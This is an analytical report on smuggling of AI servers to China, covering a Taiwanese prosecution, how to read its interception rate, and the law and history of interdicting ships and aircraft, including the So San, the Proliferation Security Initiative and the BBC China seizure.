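Proving harm could be difficult, as in the Singapore case, because the sellers made their sale. Prosecutors have a partial answer. In a statement quoted by Taipei Times (2026), they said the defendants increased the companies' compliance costs and damaged Taiwan's international image. Only the increased compliance costs are a loss to the employers.

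The choice of charges also limits the sentences. Taiwan's criminal code sets a maximum of five years each for breach of trust and forging private documents. Prosecutors asked for five years for Chang, Lin and both Wangs, three for Tsai and Flying Tiger's president, and eighteen months for Yu. They recommended leniency for Lu and Ho, who had confessed and cooperated. The longest sentence they requested was six years for Lin, for draining money from Albatron. Albatron is publicly traded, and Taiwan's securities law punishes aggravated breach of trust at such companies more severely.

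The managers at Nvidia and Super Micro could receive longer sentences than the president of the company that bought the servers. Prosecutors called Chang the "key figure" in releasing the chips and complained of his "clearly poor attitude" afterwards. If the court agrees, other managers at chip companies will probably take notice, since a bonus of tens of thousands of dollars is not worth five years in prison. Chen, who received the $21.2 million according to Focus Taiwan, is out of the court's reach for now.

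Nvidia, one of whose managers is among those indicted, told the Associated Press that it would work with Taiwanese authorities to help them resolve the allegations quickly. Super Micro said its cooperation with investigators had led to the arrests of its two employees, whom it has since dismissed, and promised to keep strengthening its compliance programme. *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026) reports that the company also said it was not itself a target. Super Micro may well have helped with the arrests, but officers already had the 56 servers when they searched its office. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had earlier criticised Super Micro's compliance programme in public.

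### Why 43 percent is too high

The table converts the servers into chips and H100-equivalents, assuming eight chips per server. Each B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, roughly the ratio of their speeds on 16-bit numbers.

| Route | Servers | Chips | H100-equivalents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 | 400 | 1,000 | delivered |
| Directly to China | 16 | 128 | 320 | delivered |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong | 8 | 64 | 160 | delivered |
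| Declared for Japan | 56 | 448 | 1,120 | stopped in Taiwan |
| Total | 130 | 1,040 | 2,600 | 43% stopped |

The 74 delivered servers supply about as much computing power as 1,480 H100s. That is almost twice the level at which the American rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips in a data centre serving Chinese companies, though it would still be a small cluster for a leading AI developer. The H100 comparison probably understates what the buyers gained if they mainly run trained models, because the B300 has more memory and is much faster than the H100 at the low-precision arithmetic often used to run them.

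Counting attempts instead of servers gives a much lower rate. Three batches carried the first 66 servers, a fourth took eight to Japan, and the fifth would have taken the last 56. Officers stopped one of the five attempts, or 20 percent. The rate by servers is higher only because the shipment they stopped was large, probably the largest of the five. If they had caught the eight servers bound for Japan and missed the 56, they would have stopped the same share of attempts but only 6 percent of the servers.

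A sample of five is also too small to support a general rate. Even if every shipment faced the same independent risk, a true rate anywhere from about 1 percent to 70 percent would be statistically compatible with one in five.

A larger problem is that the case became public because officers found something. Suppose ten groups each sent 130 servers through Taiwan, and officers stopped 56 from one group and never noticed the other nine. The only known case would show an interception rate of 43 percent, while the true rate would be 4 percent. Operation Gatekeeper's similar figure, about 42 percent, offers little reassurance because that case also became public after agents had detained goods.

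Solved cases would exaggerate the interception rate even if the authorities eventually caught every group. Suppose each shipment has a 10 percent risk of being stopped, all shipments are the same size, and a group gives up after its first loss. Some groups lose their first shipment, for a rate of 100 percent, and others deliver twenty before they lose one. The average of the groups' rates is about 26 percent, although officers stop only 10 percent of shipments, because groups that lose a shipment early pull the average up. Avoiding this bias requires dividing the total number of servers stopped by the total number sent, but the total sent is unknown.

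Prosecutors may also have missed earlier deliveries. Their count covers one order of 130 servers, which they could reconstruct from Super Micro's sales records and the suspects' documents. If Flying Tiger or its partners also bought AI servers elsewhere and delivered them, the share stopped would be lower even within this case.

The figure leaves out one benefit of the stop. It ended a scheme that had an approved buyer, willing insiders and customers waiting in China. Without the stop, Flying Tiger would probably have ordered more. But the Chinese customers can still look for another supplier. 三立新聞網 names two companies, Leading and Shanghai Yuanxi, as the alleged channels for the orders, and Taiwanese prosecutors have little chance of bringing anyone from either into court.

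## Boarding ships at sea: the So San, the Proliferation Security Initiative and a 2025 raid

In Keelung and Kuala Lumpur, officers found the servers on land, where they could enforce their own country's law. They would have had far less power over a foreign ship on the high seas, where normally only the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, has authority over it. A foreign navy needs the flag state's consent or one of a few legal exceptions to search the ship, and even then it may have no right to keep what it finds. The United States ran into this problem publicly in December 2002.

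### Fifteen missiles under the cement

On 9 December 2002 the Spanish frigate Navarra stopped a freighter called the So San in the Arabian Sea. The ships were about 600 miles from Yemen, where the Spanish were looking for al-Qaeda fighters fleeing Afghanistan (Kirgis, 2002, *Boarding of North Korean Vessel on the High Seas*). The freighter flew no flag, and somebody had obscured its name and nationality markings (Kerr, *U.S. Stops Then Releases Shipment of N. Korean missiles*). The crew refused to identify the ship and kept trying to get away after three warning shots (Los Angeles Times, 2002). Spanish marksmen then fired at cables above the deck to clear a path for commandos, who came down ropes from a helicopter.

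The ship's manifest listed 40,000 sacks of cement. Under the sacks, the commandos found 15 North Korean Scud missiles with conventional warheads and 23 containers of nitric acid for rocket engines. Spain handed the ship to the US Navy, which began taking it to the American base on Diego Garcia.

Yemen then protested that the missiles were its own, part of a long-standing order, and demanded them back. On 11 December the United States let the So San sail on to Yemen with its cargo. A White House spokesman said there was authority to stop and search the ship but "no clear authority to seize" the missiles, according to *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Ahlström, 2005), a legal study in the yearbook of SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. American officials got only a promise in return that Yemen would not pass the missiles on.

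The boarding had a fairly solid legal basis. A warship may board a ship that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality, and the So San appeared to have none, although it turned out to be registered in Cambodia. The search is harder to defend. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Dunne 2013), a SIPRI study by a former head of counter-proliferation policy at British customs, points out that checking a ship's nationality does not obviously require searching its hold.

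The United States could not find a law that the shipment had broken, so it had no legal basis for keeping the missiles. No treaty prohibited North Korea from selling Scuds to Yemen, and the Security Council did not impose sanctions on North Korean missile sales until 2006. Navies may capture contraband, meaning certain goods bound for an enemy, but only in wartime.

Spanish officials apparently thought that the false manifest was reason enough to hold the So San, but the ship was hundreds of miles from any port whose customs law it could have broken. In a port, a false manifest might have been enough. In 1999 Indian officers searched another North Korean freighter, the Ku Wol San, in an Indian port and confiscated missile equipment, apparently for Pakistan, because nobody had declared it. They later said that they would have let it through with proper papers.

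North Korea called the boarding piracy and demanded an apology and compensation.

### When a navy may board without asking

The main rules are in the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States has not joined it but accepts parts of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. A state's powers over a foreign merchant ship depend on where the ship is.

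| Location of the ship | Powers over it |
|---|---|
| In port | The port's authorities may enforce their own laws, search the ship and seize smuggled goods |
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles from the coast | The ship has a right of "innocent passage", and the coastal state may make arrests or investigate aboard only in limited cases, such as drug trafficking |
| Contiguous zone, up to 24 nautical miles | The coastal state may enforce its customs law against ships coming in or going out, but not against one that is only passing |
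| Farther out | Only the flag state has authority, with a few exceptions |

The exceptions are in Article 110. A warship may board a foreign merchant ship without the flag state's consent if it has reasonable grounds to suspect one of five things:

- The ship is engaged in piracy.
- It is engaged in the slave trade.
- It is making unauthorised radio or television broadcasts.
- It has no nationality.
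- It has the same nationality as the warship, despite flying a foreign flag or refusing to show one.

States can add to these grounds by treaty, as some have done for drug trafficking and migrant smuggling. Carrying weapons is not one of the listed grounds, so a navy can have a stronger legal basis for boarding an offshore pirate radio station than for boarding a properly flagged freighter carrying a nuclear warhead.

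Some governments have relied on self-defence instead. In the 1950s and 1960s France searched ships it suspected of carrying arms to Algeria, and the flag states objected strongly. In January 2002 Israel seized the Karine A in the Red Sea with weapons that it said were for the Palestinian Authority. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far ahead of an attack a state may act. The So San's missiles were going to a government that was not threatening Spain or the United States, so a self-defence argument would have been very weak.

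### An initiative without new powers

On 31 May 2003, less than six months after the release of the So San, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in Krakow. He said that when weapons of mass destruction or their parts were in transit, states "must have the means and authority to seize them". Eleven countries began working out how to do that, and on 4 September they issued a Statement of Interdiction Principles.

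The statement created no new authority. Ahlström describes how the emphasis moved, within a few months, from the need for new law to what states could already do under the old one. Its first principle commits participants to stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and "related materials" to and from states and groups "of proliferation concern". The participants involved in each case decide who those are. The second principle is about sharing information quickly and keeping it confidential, and the third about strengthening national and international law. The fourth lists six actions:

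- Participants will not carry such cargo, or let anyone under their jurisdiction carry it.
- They will board and search suspect ships that fly their own flag.
- They will "seriously consider" letting other states board those ships and seize the cargo.
- They will take "appropriate actions" against suspect ships in their ports and coastal waters.
- They will make suspect aircraft in their airspace land for inspection, or refuse them entry.
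- They will inspect suspect cargo when it changes ships or aircraft on their territory.

All six apply only as far as national and international law already allow. None covers boarding a foreign ship on the high seas without its flag state's consent, as Spain had done.

The So San would still be a difficult case today. Dunne considers a repeat in which the ship flies its Cambodian flag. The Spanish navy would ask Cambodia for permission to board, and could seize the missiles only if the cargo broke Cambodian law. That would depend on whether Cambodia had written the later UN sanctions on North Korea into its own law.

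Joining is easy because a government only has to endorse the statement publicly. This is a political commitment with no treaty behind it, and the government promises only what it is "able and willing" to do. Ahlström suggests that the founders chose this form because they were in a hurry, and treaties are slow to negotiate and often need parliamentary approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) reports that 105 countries and the Holy See had joined. Singapore, Japan and Thailand, which all appear in the chip cases, had endorsed the statement by 2013, but China had not.

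### Getting consent in two hours

The United States also has more binding ship-boarding agreements with individual flag states. It signed agreements with Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands in 2004, and by 2013 it had eleven. Many merchant ships sail under the flags of countries their owners have little connection to, so agreements with a few small countries can cover a lot of shipping.

Under the Liberian agreement, an American crew that meets a suspect ship claiming to be Liberian asks Liberia to confirm the registration and permit a boarding. Liberia can agree, send its own people to do the search, or refuse. If it doesn't answer within two hours of acknowledging the request, the Americans may presume that it consents. Panama also has two hours, and the Marshall Islands has four. If the search turns up evidence of weapons proliferation, the Americans may detain the ship, its crew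 and the cargo. The flag state still has the first right to seize the goods and prosecute, though it can waive this.

For ships on those registers, the agreements provide for boarding and offer at least a way to keep the cargo. It is hard to say how much they have achieved. Dunne found no public information on how many boardings had taken place under any of them. The agreements may have been used rarely or secretly, or shipowners may have agreed to turn back once they knew a boarding was likely.

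A wider treaty followed in 2005, when a protocol to an existing convention on crimes at sea made it an offence to ship weapons of mass destruction or equipment intended for making them. The protocol also set out a procedure for boarding ships with the flag state's consent. It came into force in 2010, but by 2013 several of the PSI's leading members had not ratified it.

The Security Council had meanwhile adopted Resolution 1540, in April 2004, which obliges every UN member to control the export, transit and transshipment of goods related to weapons of mass destruction. The United States also wanted the resolution to authorise interdicting suspect ships, but dropped the proposal when China and others resisted. The final text calls on states to cooperate against trafficking only in ways "consistent with international law". It therefore gave navies no new powers, though many customs officers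 could cite it when asking their governments for stronger laws.

### A mostly secret record

PSI participants generally do not publicise their interdictions, partly to protect the intelligence behind them. An official said in January 2004 that there had been at least three at sea, according to Pacific Forum (2018). The best known is the October 2003 diversion of the BBC China, which was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, but Dunne notes that later statements contradicted the American claim that it was a PSI success. There is no official test for what counts as a PSI success. Customs services were stopping such goods before 2003 and would presumably have continued without the PSI.

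Dunne writes that most real interdictions happen in port under customs law, and that boardings in international waters are extremely rare. One reason is that a boarding party may be unable to reach a particular container in a stack at sea, let alone open and search it. Officials therefore much prefer to persuade the owner to divert the ship to a friendly port. The public exercises give a misleading picture of this work. Participants held 13 by the end of 2004, seven of them about stopping ships, and the US Navy led three of the four live exercises in 2012.

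Another reason is that the authorities in some countries have to pay if they hold a shipment that turns out to be lawful. Dunne says this has made many of them reluctant to look for suspect goods, and that some will act only on evidence of an actual offence.

### The argument over legality

China at first opposed the PSI, especially intercepting ships on the high seas, which it thought could lead to clashes or even war. By February 2004 its position had softened. A foreign ministry spokesman said China agreed with the initiative's principles but worried about the legality and consequences of some of its actions, especially interceptions. Russia had similar doubts and feared that the United States would act alone, but it joined on 31 May 2004. North Korea described South Korea's later decision to take part as a declaration of war.

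Some Western lawyers also had concerns. Byers (2003), in *Policing the Seas and Skies*, warned of greater international instability if the United States brought a right of pre-emptive self-defence into the scheme. Ahlström found the statement mostly lawful but saw a problem with stopping ships in the territorial sea, because cargo alone does not make a ship's passage there non-innocent. The United States itself had taken that view in a 1989 joint statement with the Soviet Union. He also worried that the promise to respect "relevant" international law might lead outsiders to suspect that participants meant to decide for themselves which law was relevant.

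Supporters answer that every commitment in the statement is subject to international law, so an unlawful boarding would fall outside the PSI. Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, applauded the initiative for filling "a gap in our defences".

This seems a good defence of the document, but it is a weaker defence of what participants do, because a promise to obey the law is reassuring only if somebody can check whether they keep it. When a state does not disclose a boarding, or discloses it without naming the ship's flag, outsiders cannot tell whether the flag state agreed. China objected mainly to conduct of this kind, and a boarding in 2025 made its objection look more reasonable.

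### The raid off Sri Lanka

In November 2025 American special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean that was on its way from China to Iran. Faucon and Seligman (2025) first reported the raid on 12 December in *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China*, a Wall Street Journal report based on US officials' accounts. The troops seized dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the cargo was later destroyed. Ward's Reuters story, *Did US forces raid ship headed to Iran from China*, adds that the troops boarded the ship several hundred miles off Sri Lanka and that it was then allowed to continue.

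The United States had been tracking the shipment before the raid, according to TRT World's *US forces intercept ship, seize cargo destined for Iran from China* (2025). The Maritime Executive (2025) reported that the cargo was said to include spectrometers and gyroscopes, which can help make guided missiles more accurate, and that the ship was probably the MV Honestar. Officials did not name the ship or its flag, owner or crew, according to SOFREP, a military news site.

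Officials did give a purpose. The raid was part of an effort to stop Iran from rebuilding its military after its 12-day war with Israel that June, JNS (2025) reported. They do not appear to have offered a legal basis. There are four obvious candidates:

- **The flag state's consent.** This would be the simplest basis, and a flag state might well have asked for secrecy. If the ship belonged to one of the eleven registers, the United States could have used a boarding agreement. But those agreements cover weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, and officials described the goods as useful for conventional weapons. Their best argument would have been that the buyers supplied Iran's missile programme.
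- **No nationality.** The ship might have been stateless, as the So San appeared to be. That would justify the boarding but not, by itself, the destruction of the cargo.
- **UN sanctions.** A 2010 resolution on Iran, number 1929, provides for inspections on the high seas, but again with the flag state's consent. The sanctions had lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal. European governments triggered their return in September 2025, and China and Russia do not accept that the return was valid.
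- **Self-defence.** The United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, but it would have been a stretch to treat a crate of gyroscopes as part of an imminent attack.

Consent seems the most likely of these, if there was a legal basis at all. Without the ship's flag it is impossible to say.

Neither China nor Iran had responded when the story broke, according to Particle.news, a site that summarises press reports and a fairly weak source for this claim. Yemen protested within two days in 2002, but it was openly claiming goods it was entitled to buy. An Iranian or Chinese protest would have drawn attention to a trade that both governments probably preferred not to discuss.

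The two operations ended differently, though nobody has pointed to a change in the law between them that would explain why. In 2002 the United States held the missiles but gave them back for lack of legal authority. In 2025 it destroyed the goods, so the owner could not reclaim them and outsiders could not check what they were.

American forces have boarded ships much more openly since the US-Israeli war on Iran began in February 2026. Space War's *US forces board sanctioned tanker in Indian Ocean*, an AFP story from that June, reports that a US blockade of Iranian ports had turned back scores of vessels and that American forces had fired on six that refused to comply. It also quotes the US military describing its boarding of the Davina, a stateless tanker, as a "right-of-visit boarding", the same legal ground that Spain could claim in 2002. gCaptain's *Seized Iranian Oil Tankers Head Toward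 U.S. With $600 Million Cargo* (2026) reports that in September two supertankers the navy had stopped early in the war were weeks away from the United States, where authorities had promised to seize the ships and their oil. A country at war can invoke the law of blockade and contraband, but that law would not cover stopping a ship taking servers to China in peacetime.

### Would these powers reach an AI chip?

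AI chips are not weapons of mass destruction, so they could come under the PSI or Resolution 1540 only as "related materials". The resolution defines these as goods that are covered by treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists and "could be used" to design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.

There is a case for including chips. They are on the American control list, and BIS justifies its controls partly on the grounds that AI models could help weapons designers. Malaysia made the same connection when it based its permit rule on a law about weapons of mass destruction.

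The case is weak for most of the known smuggling, though. Dunne reads "related materials" as dual-use goods destined for a weapons programme, and the reported buyers of smuggled chips are mostly technology companies wanting to train and run AI models. China is one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so even a server bound for a Chinese warhead laboratory would not show that China was breaking that treaty. A flag state that did not want to annoy Beijing would have good legal grounds for refusing a boarding. States would probably need a separate arrangement for chips, perhaps as part of an agreed limit on computing power.

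The exceptions in Article 110 would rarely help either. The So San was a suspicious freighter that hid its name. Smugglers who sent servers by sea would more likely put them on an ordinary container ship with a genuine flag, among thousands of other containers. The 300 servers in the $120 million order described earlier would fit in a few containers. Stopping the ship would delay everyone else's cargo, and the boarding party might not be able to reach the right container. If the ship was due to call at Singapore or another cooperative port, it would be far easier to wait for it there.

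And if the ship flew the Chinese flag, the United States would have to ask China for permission to stop a delivery to China.

### Aircraft in flight and on the ground

Most smuggled chips go by air, where the rules are even stricter than at sea. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, every state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its land and territorial sea. Beyond that airspace, there is no equivalent of Article 110 for boarding suspect aircraft, and no practical way to board them. Dunne concludes that a PSI interdiction in international airspace has no legal basis.

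A state has three options for dealing with a suspect flight through its airspace. It can refuse permission, grant permission on condition that the aircraft lands for inspection, or order the aircraft to land once it is in the airspace. The rules depend partly on the type of flight. Scheduled services need the state's authorisation, which can come with conditions. Unscheduled civil flights, such as many cargo charters, may generally cross without prior permission but must land if told to.

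Turkey used the second option when it let an Iranian cargo aircraft bound for Syria cross its territory on condition that it make a "technical stop" at Diyarbakir. Officials there found small arms, ammunition and mortar shells that the UN sanctions on Iran prohibited. (Dunne dates this to March 2012, but the news report he cites is from March 2011.) Turkey had apparently decided as early as 2007 to ask all cargo flights from Iran to Syria to land.

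The third option can mean sending fighters, and the law limits what they may do. After a Soviet warplane shot down a South Korean airliner, flight KAL 007, states amended the Chicago Convention in 1984. Under the amendment, states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and must not endanger the people on board during an interception. An air force can escort an aircraft and order it to land, but if the pilot keeps going, the air force can lawfully do little more.

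For chips, even the milder options look impractical. A flight from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen takes about four hours, much of it over the South China Sea. Liberia has two hours to answer a boarding request, which would be half the flight. The servers may also be in the hold of a passenger jet. A country along the route would need its own law against carrying them and a good enough reason to risk a dispute with China.

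Interdiction is much simpler on the ground. The aircraft and its cargo are subject to the law of the country where they have landed, and customs officers can open the crates if that law gives them grounds. Ahlström notes that most seizures of dual-use goods sent by air happen during customs checks before departure. Malaysian officers found both of their consignments in airport warehouses between flights, which fits the PSI's last principle on transshipment. If the aircraft has already left, American officials can still use the BIS rule on returning shipments, and they would almost certainly try that before asking anyone to intercept it with a fighter.

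## The BBC China: centrifuge parts for Libya in 2003

In October 2003 the United States stopped a shipment of nuclear equipment crossing the Mediterranean without boarding the ship at sea. The German company that owned the ship, the BBC China, agreed to divert it to an Italian port, where officials removed five containers bound for Libya. Eleven weeks later Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. This interdiction has a stronger claim than any other to have changed a government's policy, though people still argue about how much it contributed.

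The containers held parts for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so an enrichment plant links thousands. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) that Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges of an advanced model. The seller was a network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who had helped build his country's enrichment programme and then sold the technology for profit.

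### From Shah Alam to Taranto

The aluminium parts came from Scomi Precision Engineering, a factory in Shah Alam, Malaysia, with about 30 permanent staff. The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004) describes an order worth about RM13 million ($3.4 million at the time) from B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who worked with Khan. The staff thought they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. Tahir sent them a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, as a consultant. Tinner took back each drawing once the part was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets. The factory sent the parts to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

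Malaysian law did not control the parts. Police later showed photographs of them to Malaysian nuclear experts, who could not confirm that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. A customs officer could therefore have opened every box and found nothing wrong.

In Dubai, someone relabelled the last shipment "used machinery" and moved it to the BBC China, according to OODA Loop (2004), a security news site. Accounts of the paperwork differ. Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, a study in the CIA's journal based partly on interviews with nine former officials, says the manifest listed used machine parts. US officials said at the time that the cargo was not on the manifest, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*. In either case, an Italian officer screening the documents would have found little evidence of the centrifuge parts.

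The ship had passed through the Suez Canal and was less than two days from Libya when it turned towards Taranto, in southern Italy. A US Navy ship escorted it to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004). It arrived on 4 October, or 3 October by Tobey's account. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, cites an account in which American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload. US military trucks then took the five containers to a guarded warehouse, and the ship was free to leave. The public learned of the operation almost three months later.

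The Malaysian police listed about 25,400 pieces from the containers, none of them rotating parts. The pieces included 2,208 casings, the outer shells of the centrifuges. At one casing per machine, that was enough for about a fifth of the planned plant.

### Spies and a shipowner

The authorities unloaded five containers by number, so they must have known in advance which five they wanted. The CIA had agents inside Khan's network, and the best known are Urs Tinner, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich. *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, by Albright and Rietz, describes a $1 million contract between the family and a CIA front company, dated 18 June 2003. According to Dawn, Urs later said on Swiss television that he had tipped off American intelligence about the delivery.

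It is uncertain how much the Tinners contributed. The Swiss judges who convicted them in 2012 complained that the Tinners had refused to show that their help made a significant difference. But Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, thought recruiting them had been very productive. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on nuclear weapons, cites the journalist Ron Suskind's account that the CIA timed the seizure for when Urs left Malaysia with his personnel file and a computer disk. The Malaysian police also say he left that October, reportedly with both.

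An agency with agents inside a network may be tempted to keep watching. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, argued that acting on the first piece of evidence may remove only the top of a network and let the rest grow back. But the goods keep moving while the agency waits. Press reports dated Urs's work for the CIA to 2000 or 2001. If they were right, the CIA had a source close to the factory's work when all four shipments left. Friedrich testified that the cooperation began only in 2003, and by then the first shipment had probably gone.

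The CIA could find the containers, but it needed others' consent to seize them. Tobey reports that Germany and Italy agreed. The shipowner's agreement may have been the most useful, because an owner can tell the captain to change course. Once the ship was in Taranto, Italian authorities could deal with it under their own law, so nobody had to establish a right to search it on the high seas.

It is unclear which flag the ship flew during the operation. Tobey and RUSI call it German-flagged, but MarineLink's *USCG Investigates Vessel in Hawaii* (2004) lists it under the flag of Antigua and Barbuda in February 2004. The owner may have changed the registration in between. If not, the flag state was Antigua and Barbuda, and the operation succeeded without any known contribution from it.

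The Americans also prepared for Khan's reaction, because a seizure would warn him that someone had betrayed him. On 25 September Tenet met Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, in a New York hotel and showed him drawings that Khan had sold abroad. Khan confessed on television early in 2004. Pakistan pardoned him and kept him under house arrest for several years.

Prosecuting the others proved harder, partly because of the CIA's role. Under American pressure, the Swiss government secretly ordered the destruction of most of the evidence against the Tinners, about 900,000 computer files. Prosecutors rebuilt their case from copies that survived. The judges thought the sentences in the plea bargain, which included no further prison time, were too light, but accepted the deal because a full trial might have collapsed. Malaysia held Tahir for four years under a security law and never charged him.

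### What got through

The containers at Taranto held the factory's fourth shipment. The first three had presumably reached Libya, because the IAEA found that suppliers had delivered many centrifuge components there by December 2003.

In March 2004, another container of components for the advanced centrifuges arrived in Libya, which reported the arrival itself. The IAEA said the container had "escaped the attention" of the authorities who seized the BBC China's cargo in October 2003. IAEA officials said that it had been on the same ship, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya*.

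That leaves a five-month gap to explain, since the ship had been two days from Libya. By mid-February the BBC China was in Hawaii, on its way to Oregon, so it almost certainly did not deliver the container itself. Someone probably unloaded the container at another port and sent it on later. The container's origin is also uncertain. The Mail & Guardian's *UK, US agents let nuclear parts slip past to Libya* (2004) traces it to Malaysia, but an expert quoted in a Reuters story in Business Recorder said that the components had been assembled in Turkey and sent through Dubai.

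Tahir told the Malaysian police that the BBC China had also carried goods from a Turkish supplier, and that nobody had stopped them. He described them as aluminium castings and a dynamo for a Libyan workshop, so it is unclear whether they were in the missed container. He also claimed that two weeks after the seizure he sent Libya electrical cabinets and voltage regulators from another Turkish supplier, again through Dubai. The police thought it suspicious that only the Malaysian goods had been stopped, but they had an interest in drawing attention to other countries. A simpler explanation is that officers who unload containers from a list miss whatever their sources did not know about. Urs Tinner worked in the Malaysian factory and could have known about its goods without knowing about the Turkish ones.

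### The dispute over credit

President Bush had announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) four months earlier, and his officials soon cited the BBC China interdiction as proof that it worked. In February 2004 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said that the PSI had "already proven its worth" by stopping the centrifuge parts.

John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time, disagreed. He told Boese, in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, that the operation was "separate" from the PSI and had grown out of earlier efforts to track Khan's network. A foreign official familiar with the operation said it was in the spirit of the PSI but not a PSI operation. Tenet later wrote that the seizure had "almost nothing to do with" the programme. But his subordinate Stephen Kappes, who led the CIA's talks with Libya, called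 the PSI the reason they could get the ship into harbour.

On 27 May 2005 Rice, by then secretary of state, still called the seizure a very important success of the PSI. Four days later, at an event for the initiative's second anniversary, she said only that the PSI had provided a "framework for action". Her spokesman acknowledged that other efforts had helped to find and stop the shipment. Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state, replied to the critics that it was impossible to say whether an interdiction involving several PSI countries was a PSI interdiction. He called reducing the initiative's work to a count of operations a "bizarre measure of success". He argued that what mattered was that interdictions were taking place and trafficking had become harder.

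Rademaker had a point. The PSI may help officials in different countries reach each other quickly and so save a day in an operation that would have happened anyway, which a count would not show. But Rice herself had given a count that same week, of 11 successful efforts in nine months. Rademaker's own test was also too generous, because he would have credited the PSI with any successful operation involving participating countries, although Germany and others had stopped such shipments before it existed.

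Tobey concludes that the United States would almost certainly have stopped the BBC China without the PSI, but that the PSI almost certainly made stopping the ship easier because Germany and Italy had just committed themselves to its principles. That seems about right, since the commitment was only one month old and the CIA had been working against Khan's network for years.

### Did the seizure disarm Libya?

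John Bolton, the under secretary of state most closely associated with the PSI, said that the seizure had a "major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision. The order of events, which comes mainly from Tobey, gives him some support:

- March 2003: Libya's intelligence chief and a son of its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, tell the British that they want to "clear the air" about the country's weapons programmes.
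- April to September: American and British intelligence officers meet the Libyans several times. Gaddafi objects to inspections but allows that technical experts might make "visits". Nobody sets a date.
- 7 October: A British officer confronts the Libyans with the seizure. They answer that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began.
- 19 to 29 October: An American and British team visits Libya for the first time, but the Libyans hold back a good deal, especially about the nuclear programme.
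- Late November: The CIA and the British confront them with more evidence.
- 1 to 12 December: On a second visit, the Libyans admit to a nuclear weapons programme and to having weapon designs from Khan.
- 19 December: Libya announces that it will disarm.

The seizure cannot have prompted Libya to start talking, because Libya had approached the British more than six months earlier. A senior US intelligence official made this argument soon after the announcement, according to the Arms Control Association. Libya also had other reasons to settle. Kappes thought Libya wanted foreign investment in its decrepit oil industry and Western education for its young people, and had been impressed by the speed of the American victory in Afghanistan. Three days before the final negotiations in London, US troops captured Saddam Hussein.

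The seizure probably changed how much Libya admitted, and how soon. After months without a date for a visit, the first team arrived within two weeks of the confrontation. RUSI points out that the parts also gave the Americans and British evidence they could show the Libyans without exposing all their sources. Keeping the seizure quiet helped too. Gaddafi's son later said that this had convinced his father that the Americans did not mean to humiliate him. But the Libyans were still concealing things three weeks later, and it took more evidence to get a full account.

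The Libyan excuse was partly plausible, because the first parts from this order had arrived before the talks began. But the last shipment left Malaysia in August 2003, during the talks, and nobody in Tripoli had cancelled it. Gaddafi may have been keeping both options open.

The Mail & Guardian reported that some IAEA officials believed Gaddafi had told the Americans about the shipment himself, to show good faith. If so, the seizure was a result of his decision to disarm, not a cause of it. Their theory is hard to reconcile with the confrontation on 7 October, when the Libyans made excuses and claimed no credit. But the account of that meeting comes largely from the Americans and British, who had reason to prefer a story in which their intelligence was decisive.

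### Would one seizure matter as much for AI chips?

The factory that made the seized parts charged about $3.4 million for all four shipments, less than the black-market price of ten H100 servers. US officials valued the seized cargo at tens of millions of dollars, perhaps because Khan's network charged Libya far more than the network had paid. The parts mattered despite the factory's low price because Libya depended on one supplier for an enormous project it could not complete alone.

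A second IAEA report under the same title, from August 2004, found that Khan's network had arranged the production and delivery of the parts for all 10,000 advanced centrifuges, so exposing the network threatened the whole plant. AI chips also come from very few sources, mainly Nvidia and TSMC, but these are lawful companies, and the smuggling happens further down the supply chain, among dealers and front companies that have little to do with one another. When agents shut down Hao Global, the alleged scheme at Super Micro carried on. To affect every smuggler at once, an intervention would have to take place where the chips are sold, through licences or checks on buyers.

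The plant also needed around a million parts, according to RUSI, or roughly 100 for each centrifuge. A centrifuge does not work if any part is missing. Libya had received no rotating parts for the advanced machines it had ordered, so the thousands of other pieces already delivered could not enrich any uranium. AI servers, by contrast, arrive complete, so the Chinese buyers in the Taiwanese case could use their 74 servers without the 56 that customs stopped. Such a loss would matter more to a company assembling a large cluster to train one model, but the company could train for longer or accept a smaller model.

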